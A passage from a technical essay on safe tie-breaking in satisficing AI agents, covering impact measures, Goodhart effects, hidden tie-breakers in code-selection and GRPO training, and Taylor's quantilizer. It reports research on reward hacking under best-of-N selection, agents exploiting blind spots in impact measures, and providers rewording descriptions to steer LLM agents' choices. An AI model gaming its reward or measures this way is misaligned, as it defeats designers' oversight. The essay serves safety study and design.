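The most direct way to make tie-breaking safer is to choose the tied plan with the smallest side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. A designer can penalize breaking the vase, but nobody can list every such object. The paper therefore discusses penalizing change to the environment in general. Its rationale is that side effects will be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect human preferences and disruption moves the world away from that state.

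The paper suggests giving the agent either a preference for reaching its goal with minimal side effects or a limited "budget" of impact. The preference can serve as a tie-breaker. The budget is a second threshold, which shrinks the acceptable set but still leaves the agent to choose among the options within budget.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) explains that if a powerful AI has little impact on the world, many otherwise unsafe goals become safe, and designers don't have to specify each thing it must protect. The paper also warns that the impact could be too low for the AI to do useful work. Satisficing partly addresses this, because doing nothing usually fails the threshold on U, so impact only breaks ties among plans that meet it.

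The designer still has to define impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two definitions. Relative reachability penalizes an action for reducing the agent's ability to reach desirable states, which encourages the agent to keep things reversible. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action for substantially changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The idea is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too.

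Many impact measures compare the world with a baseline in which the agent does nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that such a measure may lead the agent to avoid its objective, or to reach it and then restore the baseline outcome. The threshold rules out avoiding the objective, but not necessarily reaching it and then undoing the result. If U records whether the car was ever pink, painting it pink and then back to its old colour is acceptable and has less impact than leaving it pink.

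Even a very accurate measure can fail when the agent compares enough plans. In an invented example, the impact of ordinary plans is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and the measure is exact for them. One plan in 100,000 does damage that the measure leaves out, so its true impact is 1,000 but its measured impact is 0. Across all plans, measured and true impact have a correlation of 0.99. The agent draws a number of plans at random and picks the one with the lowest measured impact.

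| Plans compared | Expected true impact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Up to about 100 plans, the measure protects the designer well. After that, the growing chance of including a plan from the blind spot outweighs the small remaining gains, and by 10,000 plans the agent does worse than a random draw.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) splits a measure into the true goal and an independent error. When the error is heavy-tailed, the paper suggests that selecting a smaller top fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. A correlation of 0.99 lets a designer select the top 14%, while selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. By the same formula, selecting the best of 1,000 options would require about 0.9999995.

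Normal errors allow much stronger selection before a measure stops being useful. The paper also estimates that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors still helps to rank the best options when one selects about one in 50 billion. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that algorithms can produce heavy tails by changing the environment they operate in, as recommender systems do, and conclude that tests on fixed data are insufficient.

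An exploited measure is also likely to violate the assumption that its error is independent of the goal, because its largest errors occur on the worst options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting harder on the measure keeps improving the goal, even if the goal and error are correlated. In another example, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, and the goal falls towards its minimum as selection gets harder. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail does not prevent this decline if the errors concentrate on bad options.

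A designer can add more checks. *Defining a limited satisficer* proposes looking for variables nobody asked about that the agent has set to extreme values, and having the agent build a measure of optimization power and keep itself low on it. When a check averages over many possible goals, a few odd ones could dominate the average, so the post suggests using something closer to the worst case across goals. Each check removes some loopholes, but an agent that minimizes the combined score still searches for those that remain.

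*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reverses the order of the criteria. Its agent puts deferring to commands, keeping its off switch accessible and acting reversibly ahead of the task. Task utility therefore serves as the tie-breaker, and the agent maximizes it as far as the safety scores allow. If many plans get the same safety scores, this comes close to breaking ties by output.

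*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, considers the approach promising but finds that even defining low impact remains difficult. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) adds that someone could formally define the desired motivation and still not know how to train an AI to have it. For a designer who can write the choice rule directly, the invented example suggests using an impact measure to choose among at most a few hundred plans, then checking the chosen plan for damage the measure might have missed.

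### List order, hashes and first-found options

Breaking ties by list order may not push towards harmful options if the list is alphabetical, but it favours whoever pays if a marketplace sells the top position. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models, all since superseded, on choosing between online services that do the same job. They used ten groups of five services and rotated each list so that every service came first once.

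The effect of position was measured as the share of choices that would have to move for all five positions to be equally popular. This share would be 0 for a model that ignored position and 0.8 for one that always took the first service. It ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Models relied more on position when no service clearly dominated. Small changes to the services' descriptions also shifted the choices, so a provider could get an agent to choose its service by rewording the description, without changing the service itself.

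The pressure comes from the score's correlation with harm, and a hash makes this easier to see. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Suppose an agent breaks ties by choosing the option whose name has the highest hash. The agent is deterministic and maximizes a score, but the hash doesn't correlate with harm, so the expected harm is the same as for a random draw, however many options the agent compares.

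Randomness, conversely, does not guarantee mildness. An agent that flips a coin between the two highest-scoring options out of ten gets an expected score of 1.54 or 1.00, depending on the flip, and 1.27 on average. This agent pushes hard, whereas the deterministic agent with the hash doesn't push at all. The collapse therefore comes from breaking ties by a score that depends on the options' consequences, not from determinism alone.

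If a harmful plan happens to have the highest hash, the agent will choose it every time the same set of options comes up, whereas fresh random draws would vary. Anyone who can name the options can also rig the choice by trying a thousand names for a plan and keeping the one with the highest hash. Adding a secret key to each name before hashing prevents this rigging, as long as neither the agent nor the providers of its options know the key.

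Simon's chess player takes the first acceptable option it finds. This is as mild as a random draw if the search order is unrelated to the options' consequences. When one option in 50 is acceptable, such an agent examines about 50 on average and ignores the rest, however many remain. But planning programs often search in an order that does depend on consequences. A best-first planner always extends the partial plan that looks most promising. If its estimates never understate what a partial plan can still achieve, the first complete plan it returns has the highest possible score, and the threshold makes no difference. A planner that starts with a poor plan and improves it in small steps stops just above the threshold, so it puts little further pressure on U.

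An observer cannot distinguish these planners by their choices alone. Dean notes that satisficing can fit any set of choices if either the search order or the threshold can change. He reports an experiment that avoided this problem by recording which option people would have picked at each moment while they looked for the largest of several sums. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a log of the options the planner generated, in order, with their scores.

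People in the experiment also became more selective when they had more options. For the simpler sums, the estimated level at which they stopped searching rose from 9.5 with ten options to 15.5 with forty, although Dean's model predicts no change. An AI agent that learned to search as people do might do the same, which is another reason to write the threshold down.

### A checklist for a proposed tie-breaker

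1. Write down the whole rule, including the order in which the search generates options and what happens when s itself ties.
2. Estimate how many acceptable options the agent will compare, and how much s varies among them.
3. Have people rate the harm of a random sample of acceptable options, and calculate its correlation with s. Multiply by the expected maximum for a first estimate, and treat it as too low if harm has a heavy tail.
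4. Run the agent once with s and once with a keyed hash in its place, then compare the harm of the plans it chooses. The difference estimates the pressure on harm.
5. Inspect the options with the highest s for costs that fall on others, damage that the measure leaves out, and processes that continue after the agent counts itself as finished.
6. Find out who can raise an option's s without improving the option, including the agent itself.
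7. Repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times as much search. If the harm rises, limit the number of options or change the tie-breaker.

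## Finding tie-breakers in trained AI systems

A designer can apply that checklist only to a tie-breaker they know about. Some current AI systems use a pass mark followed by a second score even though nobody set out to build a satisficer. Engineers present these rules as ways to gain accuracy or save computation. Calling them satisficers with tie-breakers is an interpretation based on the form of the rules.

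### Filtering candidates and ranking the rest

Many programming systems have a language model write several candidate programs for the same task, discard those that fail some check, and return the remaining program with the highest score. The programs that pass the check form the acceptable set, and the score is the tie-breaker among them.

The system in *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) keeps the programs that parse as Python and run without an error. It then returns the program whose numerical representation is most similar to the question's. Running without an error is a low threshold, since a program can meet it and still give the wrong result. The similarity score may therefore largely determine which program is returned. A program could score higher because its variable names repeat the question's wording, even if it works no better.

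*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which requires a program to compile, contain at least 40 tokens (words or fragments of words) and have a non-negative score for its structure. If no candidate qualifies, the system relaxes the requirements until one does, much as Simon's chooser lowers its aspiration level. It then groups similar programs and submits the highest-ranked program from each group. The ranking is based on how often the same code appeared, how long the model's output was, and when the model generated it.

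A system can also break ties without a second score. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model predicts which public tests each candidate would pass, and the system picks at random among the candidates with the most predicted passes.

A good ranking score can add a lot of accuracy. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compares ways of selecting among the attempts of agents that repair software. Selecting with generated tests alone or a learned verifier alone levelled off at 42–43% of tasks solved, while combining the two reached 51%. The generated tests often failed to distinguish between attempts, and improving them helped more than adding attempts. Five more runs of the agent that writes the tests raised the success rate from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more repair attempts, on top of the original 16, raised it to 48.4%. *Satori-SWE* (2025) also combines tests with a reward model,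 a model trained to score answers. Its agent solved 35.8% of tasks with its single most likely answer and 41.6% when the system chose among 50 answers.

How much extra candidates help depends on the score used to rank them. In *SWE-World* (2026), three verifiers ranked attempts by the same repair agent, which solved 55.0% of tasks with one attempt. With eight attempts to choose from, a verifier that predicts a detailed test report raised this to 68.2%, while two older verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The solve rate stopped improving at about five attempts with one of the older verifiers and fluctuated from three onwards with the other.

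Larger pools of candidates can make the result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) had several reward models pick the best of N answers to school mathematics problems, and accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew. Subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score removed the decline. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots and found that, as N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With 75 candidates, drawing one at random with weights based on score, instead of taking the top one, helped modestly, but no single weighting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

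*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The results for the best verifier in *SWE-World* fit the first pattern up to eight attempts, and those of the mathematics experiment fit the second.

The mathematics and robot experiments rank whole pools of candidates, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking by score among candidates that have already passed a test. Tests remove only the failures they detect, so ranking could still favour the ones they miss. An experimenter could measure this by keeping the tests fixed and tracking true quality as the number of passing candidates grows. *R2E-Gym* comes closest by going from 16 to 21 attempts, but that range is too small to show whether quality eventually falls.

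### Training on pass or fail plus a small penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a correct answer of 50 tokens then gets the same reward as one of 2,000. Developers who want shorter answers often subtract a small penalty for length, which acts as a tie-breaker among correct answers.

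A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It then calculates an advantage for each answer i from its reward R:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations either add a small constant to the standard deviation or skip the group, so that the group has no effect on the model.

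A length penalty breaks this tie. Suppose every answer in the group passes, and the penalty is β for each token of the length L. The reward is then 1 − βL_i, its mean is 1 − β × mean(L), and its standard deviation is β × std(L). Ignoring the small constant, the advantage is

A_i = −β(L_i − mean(L)) / (β × std(L)) = −(L_i − mean(L)) / std(L).

The weight β cancels out. For example, four passing answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have a mean length of 250 and a standard deviation of 111.8. Their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 0.001 or 0.00001. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16.) If the small constant is 10⁻⁶, a common value, the advantages halve only when β falls to about nine billionths.

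In a mixed group, β keeps its influence because most of the standard deviation comes from the difference between passing and failing. The table shows the advantage of the 100-token answer minus that of the 300-token answer. In the second row, the 400-token answer fails and earns 0.

| Group | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All four answers pass | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The longest answer fails | 0.05 | 0.57 |

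Even a small length penalty provides the whole training signal when every answer passes. GRPO keeps shifting probability towards shorter passing answers as long as their lengths differ, whereas argmax picks a single option. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model can limit this shift.

Groups with uniform results can make up most of the training data. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pass/fail rewards and found that the share of answers with zero advantage grew from about 40% to 69%. That share includes answers from groups where every answer failed, but according to the paper, uniform groups should become more common as a model improves. A tie-breaker added to such training would therefore gain influence as the model got better at passing.

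### What the cancellation does in practice

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a penalty on redundant checking, the text a model writes after settling on its answer. But β still affected the results in their GRPO runs, where the smaller of two penalties gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. Mixed groups, where β doesn't cancel, could account for this.

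*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) finds the cancellation with a different tie-breaker, which rewards features of the model's reasoning such as its confidence. An answer passes if it matches the most common answer in its group. The tie-breaker can change a reward by at most 0.05, while passing and failing answers differ by at least 1.95. But in a unanimous group, normalization stretches the small differences to about the same size as ordinary advantages, so limiting the size of a bonus doesn't limit its influence. And since a group can agree on a wrong answer, the tie-breaker may be choosing among wrong answers.

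The clearest experimental evidence comes from groups of training attempts that all fail. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a reward for success and a small extra reward for getting better at predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group fails, the extra reward alone can determine the advantages. The workshop agent that maximizes V behaves similarly when no plan is acceptable.

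Wang varied the weight of the extra reward from 0.01 to 0.1. The size of the advantages showed no trend, and the agents' final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. The agents had learned to predict their observations almost perfectly by staying in predictable situations. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. This isolates the cause well, although the work is a preprint by a single researcher.

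The evidence on length penalties is less clear. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters that initially solved 88.8% of a set of mathematics problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. They gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and trained the model twice with different random seeds. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, and the other at 59.6% and 591 tokens. In three further runs, they also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, and accuracy fell to between 61% and 67% in all three.

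Lee and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on penalties for long wrong answers. They argue that the resulting advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group become similar. But the reward formula they give for these three runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. And in their own calculation for a group of two, the advantage stays at a size of exactly 1 however small the difference in length, because of the same cancellation described earlier. All four collapsed runs included the bonus for short correct answers, so it could have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the others.

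The proposed method lowers the weight of the brevity bonus when accuracy drops. By the same algebra, lowering the weight cannot weaken the pressure toward brevity in a group where every answer is correct, unless the weight reaches zero. The method still cut length by 62% while keeping accuracy about the same, perhaps because it also adapts the target length and because the weight does matter in groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

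### Ways to restore the weight

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants that treat the standard deviation differently, including Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by it. In the example with β = 0.0001, removing the division makes the advantages +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, so a small penalty has a small effect. But removing it can cause other problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call software tools in a required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but without the division, none did, on average over five runs.

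DAPO drops uniform groups, and Chang and colleagues adopt it for that reason. Their models learned much faster to write short answers with DAPO than with GRPO, but the researchers attribute this to another part of DAPO, a gradual penalty for very long answers. Dropping all-pass groups also removes the pressure to be brief on questions the model always answers correctly, where shortening may be least risky. The filter has to use the pass results alone. A filter that checks for identical total rewards will miss these groups, because the length penalty makes their rewards differ.

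Other methods limit the length penalty so that it doesn't overrule correctness. *DRPO* (2025) illustrates the problem with six answers, three of them correct. The length penalty lowers the rewards of the correct answers from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones get 0. The third still has a higher reward than any wrong answer, but its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

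*SmartThinker* (2026) prevents this by capping the weight in proportion to the share of wrong answers in the group. If no answer is wrong, the cap is zero, so no positive weight satisfies the condition. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets the penalty so that an answer of average length with the highest reward doesn't get a negative advantage. According to the paper, this can still fail when every answer earns the highest reward.

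Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately, multiply each result by its own weight, and then add them up. When every answer passes, the correctness part is zero and the length part keeps its weight. If the length penalty in the example had a weight of 0.1, the advantages would be about +0.13, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.13. The method then rescales all groups in a batch together, which preserves the difference between groups with weak and strong pressure.

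They also tested a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens that the model received only if its answer was correct. This explicitly puts the pass mark before the tie-breaker. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters got the following results.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
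| Separate normalization | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When even wrong answers could earn the length reward, halving the reward's weight barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. When the reward was conditional on a correct answer, lowering its weight steadily increased that number. Liu and colleagues say the first result occurred because writing a short answer is easier than writing a correct one. Their training also used DAPO's method of selecting groups, so the comparison doesn't test the cancellation directly.

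### Maximizing one objective up to a threshold

Thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning comes closest to deliberate satisficing. The designer ranks several objectives and sets a threshold for each. The agent maximizes the first objective only up to its threshold, then uses the next one to choose among the remaining actions. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the method to self-driving cars and builds on an earlier learning rule by Gábor and colleagues.

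The method uses a function Q(s, a), which gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. (Here, s is a state, not a tie-breaking score.) The method replaces Q with min(τ, Q), where τ is the threshold, so all actions with a Q of at least τ tie. Since Q is already an expected value, this is a threshold on expected utility, not a cap on each outcome.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a threshold rule for agents that should follow norms while earning rewards. For each objective in turn, the agent keeps the actions that meet the threshold, or those with the highest Q-value if none does. The algorithm returns a set of actions, so the program still needs a tie-breaking rule if several remain. The paper also calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary.

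*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a new class of problems on which methods based on Q fail. One reason is that different states can need different thresholds. Suppose a workshop has to make 100 units in a day and has made 60 by noon. In the afternoon it can make another 40 units at low cost or another 90 at a higher cost. Q counts only future units, so the threshold should fall to 40 at noon. If it stays at 100, both options fall short, so the agent maximizes the afternoon's output by making 90 units and ends the day with 150.

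The agent's choices also don't always maximize Q, which can prevent learning from converging. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of deriving each choice from Q. It demonstrates the method on three case studies.

### Tie-breakers inside library functions

A single line of code can also contain a tie-breaker. When several values tie for the maximum, the argmax function in the Python library NumPy returns the position of the first one. If a program stores 1 for each plan that passes and 0 for each that fails, argmax picks the first passing plan, as in Simon's rule. If every plan fails, all the values are 0 and argmax picks the first plan without a warning, so the program should check that at least one plan passed before it uses the result.

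Research code often breaks ties by order too. Gwak and Ritter resolve equal scores by generation order and tied votes by first occurrence.

### How to test for a hidden tie-breaker

A tester can find a hidden tie-breaker by keeping the pass condition fixed, varying the secondary score and seeing what changes. For a system that selects among candidates, the tester can save a pool of passing candidates and choose from it repeatedly, using the score, the reversed score and random selection. All the candidates pass the original test, so the tester has to compare the choices on something else that matters, such as safety, harm to others or the quality of the reasoning.

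Gwak and Ritter ran such a comparison with two small models. They kept only the correct answers and broke ties among them by the model's confidence, by a measure of how its uncertainty varied along the answer, or at random. A separate language model, which was not told which rule had selected each answer, then graded the reasoning. For the smaller model, answers picked by confidence won against random ones more often than they lost, by 13.2 percentage points, while those picked by the uncertainty measure lost more often than they won, by 7.7 points.

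Results from selection may not carry over to training. Gwak and Ritter also used the scores to weight correct answers as training examples. Weighting by the uncertainty measure improved average accuracy by 1.93 percentage points over equal weights (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.44), even though the measure had picked worse reasoning in selection. A tester should therefore evaluate a training reward by training with it.

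For training, the basic comparison is between runs with the secondary term off, at its normal weight, and at a tenth of that weight. If the last two behave alike and differ from the first, normalization may be cancelling the weight. Each setting needs several random seeds, since Lee and colleagues got final accuracies 25 points apart from the same reward. As a further control, Gwak and Ritter suggest shuffling the secondary rewards among the passing answers in each group. The advantages keep the same sizes but no longer depend on what the answers contain. If a change in behaviour persists after shuffling, the content of the score did not cause it.

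A tester who cannot see the code can offer the system pairs of options that both meet the threshold and differ in only one respect, such as length, price or the name of the provider. The tester should present each pair in both orders. If the system has no preference about length, it should choose the shorter option in about 50 of 100 independent trials, and the chance that it does so 65 or more times is about 0.2%. The tester should also check that both options do meet the threshold. If shortening an answer makes it fail, a preference for the longer one may come from the threshold rather than the tie-breaker.

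## Replacing the tie-breaker with a weighted random draw

A designer who finds a harmful tie-breaker can replace it with a random draw. The simplest is a uniform draw, in which the agent picks one member of the acceptable set at random, with the same chance for each. The agent then has no score to maximize when choosing among acceptable options. Because optimization pressure is the distance from this uniform draw, the draw itself has zero optimization pressure.

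An agent that exerts no pressure can still do a lot of harm. In the workshop, plans A, B, C and D clear the threshold of 100 units, so the expected harm of a uniform draw is

(1 + 2 + 1,000 + 300) / 4 = 325.75.

That is worse than breaking ties by cost (300) or by list order (1), because the draw gives plan C a one-in-four chance.

A uniform draw also depends on how the planner lists its plans. Suppose it lists 97 versions of plan C that differ only in the colour of the factory walls. The acceptable set then has 100 members, and the expected harm rises to 973, although the workshop can't do anything new. An agent that assembles plans from small steps has the same problem on a larger scale, since there are usually many more strange ways to reach a target than ordinary ones.

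### Taylor's quantilizer

The remedy is to give ordinary options more weight. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as a formalization of satisficing and as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. A quantilizer chooses in four steps.

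1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each option x a probability p(x). This could be the probability that a person in the same position would choose x.
2. It ranks the options by utility, highest first.
3. It goes down the ranking and adds up the base probabilities until they reach a chosen fraction q, such as 0.1.
4. It draws one option from this top fraction, with chances proportional to the base probabilities.

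Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses x. Then

Q(x) = p(x)/q if option x lies wholly inside the top fraction, and Q(x) = 0 if x lies wholly below it.

If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent follows the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches a maximizer, but only over options that the base distribution sometimes produces.

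Suppose the designer has watched many managers run such workshops and estimated how often they choose each plan. The table ranks the plans by output and shows what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does.

| Plan | Output (U) | Harm | Base probability | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| B | 120 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.999 |
| D | 101 | 300 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
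| E | 90 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Plan C accounts for 0.0001 of the top tenth, and plan B for the remaining 0.0999. Dividing both by 0.1 gives the last column. The expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 2, or about 3.0. The managers cause an expected harm of 4.17, and a maximizer of output causes 1,000. Listing 97 versions of plan C would not change these figures, because the versions would share its base probability of 0.0001.

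### Why harm rises at most 1/q-fold

The quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. An option inside the top fraction becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, an option at the cut-off gets at most that, and every other option gets nothing. So for every x,

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q.

Now let h(x) be the harm of option x, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all options gives

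Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x)h(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the people it draws on, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

The designer can use this bound without knowing h. An impact measure fails on damage that it leaves out, but the bound covers every kind of damage, including kinds the designer never thought of, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause it. Its weakness is that it depends on the base distribution. If managers accidentally burned down one workshop in 20, a bound of ten times that rate would be worthless.

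In the workshop, the bound for q = 0.1 is 41.7, far above the actual expected harm of 3.0. The two values would be equal if all the harm came from options wholly inside the top fraction. For instance, if plan C were the only harmful plan, the expected harm would rise exactly tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. Other values of q give the following results.

| q | Chance of plan C | Expected harm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
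| 1 | 0.01% | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.31 | 0.03% | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 41.7 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 12.0 | 417 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 102 | 4,170 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,000 | 41,700 |

The expected harm does not rise steadily as q falls. At q = 0.31 the top fraction includes all of plan D, but at q = 0.1 plan B has displaced it. The bound only limits how large the expected harm can be for a given q, so it doesn't show these changes.

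Expected output is a poor guide too. The 0.1-quantilizer makes 120 units in 999 cases out of 1,000, but the remaining chance of plan C adds 1,000 units to its average, bringing it to 1,120.

### The optimality theorem

Other rules, such as sampling directly from the base distribution, also keep expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the true non-negative harm function is. Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U of all rules with this guarantee.

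The proof first shows that a rule with the guarantee can't give any option x a probability above p(x)/q, where p is the base distribution. If it did, the true harm function might put all the harm on x, and the rule's expected harm would then exceed the limit. Under these caps, a quantilizer gets the most utility because it fills the best option up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

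The theorem assumes that harm is never negative, that the agent can rank the options by U, and that it chooses once among whole options. Repeated draws raise other problems that need separate treatment. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows nothing about which options are harmful. A designer who knows that plan C is dangerous should delete it, and the 0.1-quantilizer will then always take plan B and cause a harm of 2.

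### Choosing q

The theorem leaves q to the designer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's bound in a form that helps with the choice. Suppose the true value of an option is U minus a hidden loss that is never negative, and that under the base distribution this loss averages at most k. The expected true value of a q-quantilizer is then at least

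E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the average utility of the options it draws. Lowering q raises both terms, so it helps only while the gain in utility outpaces the growth of k/q.

For example, let the utilities under the base distribution follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k be 0.1.

| q | Average utility | Largest expected loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
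| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.18. If the options differed little in utility, no value of q below 1 would be worth the risk, and the agent should just imitate. Using this formula requires an estimate of k in the same units as U, which is hard to get for losses nobody has listed. But the designer can still work out how large k would have to be before the chosen q became a mistake.

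### A fixed fraction compared with a fixed threshold

A designer can also keep the threshold and draw at random from the acceptable plans, weighting each by its base probability. In the workshop, this means leaving out plan E and dividing the other base probabilities by their sum, 0.81. The expected harm is then 4.17 / 0.81, or about 5.15.

This rule makes every acceptable option 1/P times as likely, where P is the base probability that an option meets the threshold, so harm rises by at most a factor of 1/P. Unlike a quantilizer's q, which the designer chooses, P depends on how hard the task is. The table compares the restricted draw with a 0.1-quantilizer.

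| Chance that a base option meets the threshold | Restricted draw: success | Restricted draw: largest rise in harm | 0.1-quantilizer: success | 0.1-quantilizer: largest rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 100% | 1.23-fold | 100% | tenfold |
| 0.1 | 100% | tenfold | 100% | tenfold |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000-fold | 1% | tenfold |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 1,000,000-fold | 0.001% | tenfold |

A threshold guarantees that the agent picks a good enough option if there is one, while a fraction keeps it close to ordinary behaviour. When good options are common, the threshold is the milder rule, because the quantilizer draws only from the top tenth even though four fifths of the options are good enough. Drawing from the top tenth lowers the harm in the workshop only because plan B outranks plan D. If plan D made 130 units instead of 101, the 0.1-quantilizer would choose it almost 10% of the time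 and cause an expected harm of 32.5, while the restricted draw would still cause 5.15.

The threshold no longer offers protection when good options are rare. If it is raised to 1,000 units, plan C is the only acceptable plan, so the restricted draw always chooses it, as a maximizer would. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses plan C once in a thousand draws and otherwise misses the target.

A designer can set both a threshold and a minimum for P. The agent estimates P by drawing, say, 1,000 options from the base distribution and counting how many are acceptable. If at least 100 are, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise, it stops and asks for help. Up to sampling error, the agent then keeps harm within ten times the base level and never returns a plan that falls short of the threshold. But it refuses hard tasks, including some it could have done safely.

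Another variant accepts every option whose score is within, say, 10% of the best score. In the workshop, that leaves only plan C, since the other plans fall far short of its million units. Capping the counted output at 100 lets all five plans qualify, including plan E with its 90 units. The rule therefore accepts moderate plans only when the best score is not far above theirs.

### Ties at the cut-off

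A quantilizer also needs a rule for ties when several options have the same utility and only some of them fit into the top fraction. It can split the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities, or put them in some order and fill the fraction from the front. Carey's version allows any order. Either way, no option's probability exceeds p(x)/q, so the bound holds.

Within the bound, though, the order in which the quantilizer ranks plans can still act as the old tie-breaker. Suppose the workshop agent ranks plans only by whether they reach 100 units. Plans A to D then tie at the top with a combined base probability of 0.81, and a 0.1-quantilizer keeps only 0.1, less than an eighth of that. If it divides this 0.1 among the four plans in proportion to their base probabilities, the result is the restricted draw, with an expected harm of 5.15.

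If a programmer has sorted tied plans by cost, plan D comes first. It fills 0.0099 of the 0.1 probability in the top tenth and plan B fills the rest, so the agent takes plan D 9.9% of the time and the expected harm is 31.5. Such ties are common when U is coarse, as with a pass/fail test or a rating from 1 to 5. Sharing the top tenth among tied plans in proportion to their probability avoids the problem and takes one extra line of code.

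### When the guarantee disappears

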